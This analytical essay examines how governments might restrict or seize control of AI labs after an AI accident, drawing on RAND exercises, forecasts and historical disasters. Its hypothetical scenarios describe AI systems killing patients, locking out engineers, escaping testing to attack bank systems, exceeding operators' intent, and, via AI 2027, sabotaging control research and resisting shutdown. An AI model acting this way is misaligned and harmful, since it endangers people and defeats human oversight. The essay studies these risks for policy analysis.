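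The researchers applied these conditions to pandemics, military command systems, armed robots, drone software and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Many of these scenarios could backfire by increasing demand for AI. A pandemic would probably lead to more spending on AI for medicine, and a successful military system would make other armies want one. The researchers concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an appropriate response.

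All of those examples involve people using AI, often deliberately to do harm. An accident with a commercial product would be easier to attribute to AI and more likely to cause a backlash against it, because there would be no terrorist or foreign army to blame. An "appropriate" response is also one that reduces the risk of human extinction, which is a much higher standard than restriction. A licensing law that slowed the labs by a year might not meet that standard.

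An accident also doesn't seem to need all eight. Three Mile Island can't have been a complete surprise to people who had watched *The China Syndrome* the week before. The film probably made the reaction stronger, because its audience already knew what a meltdown was and why to fear it.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue more generally that people have to understand a danger beforehand to recognise what a disaster means. They imagine a misaligned AI that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it decides this would minimise suffering and cost. In their scenario, one hospital reports a power cut, another reports a faulty software update, and families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and some are arguing about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive at all.

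This may underestimate how quickly engineers can find a shared fault. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, and the company identified the cause the same day. But CrowdStrike wanted to find the fault, and nothing was concealing it. An AI that killed patients in a different way at each hospital would be much harder to identify as the cause.

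People could also get used to AI accidents. RAND (2026), a research organisation that advises the US government, warns that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with advanced AI. A shock can even speed up a technology's development. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But Sputnik was a rival's success rather than an accident, so it is a better guide to how Americans would react to a Chinese breakthrough than to an AI accident.

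Some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. If Anyone Builds It, by MIRI researchers, suggests that prepared politicians could likewise use a minor AI accident to win a ban on superintelligence, which is the best counterexample to the researchers' own pessimism. That seems possible, but the best-prepared people in Washington today include security officials who want to use the models, and an accident would give them an opportunity too.

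### Acting before a disaster

According to an argument from August 2026, governments don't need a disaster to act on AI. Earlier dangers mostly threatened other people, so politicians could wait until the public forced them to act. A single AI accident might kill everyone, including the politicians, and once they realise this they should treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. The main precedent is nuclear weapons, since governments understood how destructive these would be before anyone had exploded one.

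The atomic bomb is a strange precedent for people who want less AI, because the governments that understood it first hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the terms and built tens of thousands of warheads. A US president who became convinced that AI could kill everyone might well decide to take control of it before China built it.

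Warnings have also had a limited effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) looks at a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement got a lot of attention, but there is little strong evidence that it or similar warnings made people more interested in regulation.

Congress may already have enough public support to restrict AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that the institute did on 10 and 11 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The poll found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. After the attack, members of both parties sponsored a bill, but Congress didn't hold a vote on it.

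International rules may be the hardest thing to get without a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that rapid progress may come only when inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore, and that an AI crisis could give countries a brief chance to cooperate. It points out that Chernobyl led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. Within five months of the accident, countries adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, but it only required governments to warn one another and did not close any reactors.

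### A takeover by the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of state control in June 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge. The government would not necessarily own the labs. He likened their likely relationship to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

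Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about military power. He thinks superintelligence would decide wars, so the US government would no more leave it to a start-up than it would have left the atomic bomb to one. He also argues that only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. He expects a growing consensus among scientists and officials to trigger government control, helped along by "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or by the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

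An accident could contribute to the government AI project that Aschenbrenner predicted by showing how powerful the models are. In his account, officials who saw an agent break into a bank would conclude that they needed a more capable one. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre in 2026 or 2027, and it arguably has. But the government has so far asked the labs for voluntary access and audits, and the labs haven't merged. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, which isn't surprising because technical trends are steadier than political coalitions.

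*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, describes an accident that the lab catches in time. An invented company, OpenBrain, uses its models to develop better ones. By August 2027 the White House fears losing to China. If necessary, it plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from weaker American labs and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. Rival labs ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company.

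In September OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, has been sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. The news leaks in October, and a public backlash and congressional subpoenas follow, according to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*. The government then increases its oversight of the company. Evidence of misalignment is enough to prompt this, even though nobody has died, because the government already depends on the model and worries that the model can't be trusted.

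In the slowdown ending, one of the scenario's two, the company shuts down Agent-4. A follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, suggests that such a model would probably not go "without a fight".

The mild response to the July attack is some evidence against this prediction. The response may have differed from the predicted one because OpenAI's models were much less capable than Agent-4 and the government could still do without them. *AI 2027* is probably a better guide to a later accident than to one in the next few months.

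### Control in stages

Others expect the government to acquire control gradually. Proponents of the soft nationalisation theory point out that frontier AI has attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employs tens of thousands of people, so a single government project would be legally and financially difficult. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, including limits on customers, staff vetting, security rules and share purchases. They expect officials to use a few at a time and stop once they have what they want, mostly control over uses that affect national security. They don't expect officials to slow the labs down unless China agrees to do the same.

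Critics of this view reply that a frightened enough government would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. This objection is fair, and the theory's own most extreme example supports it. In that story, set in 2035, a biotechnology company develops an AI technique that makes it easy to design deadly viruses. The government buys the company outright and bans private research on the technique. It thus takes control of the work and also cuts it back, which seemed to be the least common combination in the opening table.

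The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington beyond reporting and permission requirements to running parts of the labs' work: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. None of these is a safety accident, but the essay includes a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the exceptional conditions for outright nationalisation. It also says a major safety incident could lead Beijing to take tougher measures. China would probably start with tighter licensing, party officials inside the lab and control over its computing power, so it would restrict the lab and take charge of it at the same time.

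The omission of accidents from the American list looked reasonable after the July attack, when Washington demanded no new permissions. The Cairo Review's prediction of steady escalation looks weaker, because the Commerce Department gave up its licence requirement for Fable 5 after eighteen days and a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. But The Cairo Review also predicted that control would grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, and nothing in the rest of 2026 contradicts that.

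### Exercises, forecasts and surveys

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which RAND tried to find out what officials would do in an invented crisis. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

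In the first half, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They noted that the United States could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

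In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could. At least some players in each run also argued for developing AI faster for cyberdefence. Many thought the government would need the labs' experts to understand the attacker. Smith and colleagues do not report anyone proposing to license the labs or take them over.

This is useful evidence about the first week but much weaker evidence about the following year, because the players represented security departments and had an attack to stop. The scenario also didn't name a lab that had made the agents, so there was no company to punish or seize. A group playing the leaders of Congress, with a culprit and an angry public, might have chosen differently. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used a larger group of 119 people in ten exercises about the accidental release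 of a virus designed with AI, but its subject was misuse.

Forecasters have estimated the chance of state control, but apparently not how an accident would change it. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) showed a 20% chance, based on 82 forecasters, that the government would take control of a company or project before 2029. This forecast predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the July attack.

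The 20% figure only loosely limits how likely a takeover would be after a serious accident. If there were a 50% chance of such an accident before 2029, the chance of a takeover given an accident could be at most 40%, since 50% of 40% is 20%. If the chance of an accident were 25%, the limit would be 80%. The true figures would be lower, because some takeovers would happen without an accident.

Survey researchers could use existing methods to study what the public would demand after an AI accident. The questionnaire for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows people pairs of proposed AI rules that differ in whether governments or technology firms write them, whether they aim at safety or innovation, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. An experimenter could show half the participants a news report of an AI accident first, add a government takeover to the options, and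 see whether the answers changed. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so predictions about what the public would demand rest mostly on the example of nuclear power.

### When a commercial product kills many people

Suppose forty American cities use the ambulance agent from the first section, one update causes it to lock out engineers in all of them, and three hundred people die over a weekend.

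Restriction seems the likelier response. The victims had no say in the risk, everyone knows whose product it was, and the lab can't keep the deaths secret. The government could also give up this one product easily, because cities can return to their old software or buy another lab's. The agent would be off within hours, probably because the lab withdrew it or the cloud company hosting it stopped running it. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies are becoming informal regulators of AI, and they might be the first outsiders to use their power to refuse service.

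Congress would then have a bill ready, the AI Kill Switch Act, and this accident would easily exceed its threshold of ten deaths. Congress might also require licences for agents that run emergency services. A general limit on training new models is much less likely, because the armed forces and the stock market would still depend on the labs. The aftermath would probably look more like *Deepwater Horizon* than Three Mile Island, with a suspension of some months, a new agency, and a company that stays in private hands if it can pay. Restrictions could go further in Europe, where the Commission can already withdraw a model.

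If congressional leaders haven't scheduled a vote within about a month of the accident, decisions will probably shift to the security officials who already deal with the labs, and the government will end up taking control of AI rather than restricting it.

### When an internal model causes large damage

In the second case, a lab is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes, breaks into the systems that banks use to settle payments, and corrupts a week of records. Nobody dies, but the damage comes to $30 billion. The lab has classified contracts with the intelligence agencies.

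State control is more likely here. The lab has no product to withdraw, so the main question is who should keep the model. The agencies have secure buildings, staff with clearances and an existing contract. They would have a strong reason to want the model, since it has just broken into some of the best-defended networks in the country. The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to a model in testing, even if Congress had passed it. An independent lab facing claims of $30 billion might also need public money, and officials would ask for something in return, as they did with TEPCO.

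Formal nationalisation would still be unlikely. The government could take over a single job, as it did with airport screening, and require the lab to test dangerous models in a federal facility. Bank regulators could restrict AI by stopping banks from using the lab's products, but they have no authority over what the lab trains.

After the July attack, OpenAI locked up its prototype itself, and no agency is known to have asked for it. That is a reason to be cautious about this prediction, although agencies would be far more interested in a model that had done $30 billion of damage. Where the model's weights were a few weeks later, and whether the accident report was secret, would help show whether the government was taking control. If the lab's researchers needed security clearances to keep working with their own model, the government would have begun to do so.

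### When the accident happens inside a government project

Suppose an intelligence agency is using a frontier model to search a rival's networks for weaknesses. The model goes further than its operators intended and shuts down hospital computers in an allied country, and some patients die.

The project would very probably continue under tighter custody, because the agency badly needs it, nobody outside the government could refuse it a licence, and most people would not know it existed. Officials might blame an operator, require a second person to approve each operation and give an inspector more power. If the inspector had real authority, as the Navy's submarine safety programme did after the *Thresher* sank, the model might become safer, but it would not become less powerful.

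Any restriction would most likely come from the allied government. Spain stopped American planes from carrying nuclear weapons over its territory after Palomares, and a country that hosted the agency's data centres could demand something similar. The agency would agree most readily if it had another method that worked about as well, as the United States did when it ended its bomber patrols.

Outsiders would have little evidence at first of how the government would respond. A senior official might resign without much explanation, or an ally might suddenly review its agreements with the agency. If members of Congress held a public hearing, their questions would be the best early evidence. Restriction would have become possible if they asked why the agency had such a model at all. After the *Thresher* disaster they asked about pipe joints instead, and the submarine programme was not under threat.

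### When blame stays disputed for a year

A commenter on the 2022 post imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In this scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, there is a fairly convincing case that an AI was responsible, but nobody knows which one, and the disaster is no longer news.

A more ordinary version would be a four-day grid failure in several states in January. The logs show that an AI agent gave the commands, but also show signs of a foreign intrusion. The lab believes that someone stole the agent's credentials, and the electricity company blames a contractor.

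For the first year, governments would probably not restrict the labs much. Legislators who opposed a new law could say that the facts weren't yet known, and the lab's lawyers would agree. Officials would still take the measures that RAND's players favoured regardless of who was to blame, such as stronger defences for the grid and more AI to run them. If the foreign explanation seemed plausible, the intelligence agencies would get more money and a larger role in the labs' security. An accident caused by AI could therefore lead to more AI and more state control. The pessimists' conditions fit this case best, because without attribution there is little backlash against the labs.

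A restriction could still come later if the investigators were convincing. After Three Mile Island, an outside commission had six months to investigate, and it published its report while people still cared. The Soviet government kept control of the evidence from Sverdlovsk, and the public waited 13 years for an explanation.

The first thing to notice would be who investigates. An independent commission with a deadline and access to the lab's logs would keep restriction possible. If the president instead gave the job to the intelligence agencies and began calling the blackout an attack in the first week, the labs would probably get larger government contracts.
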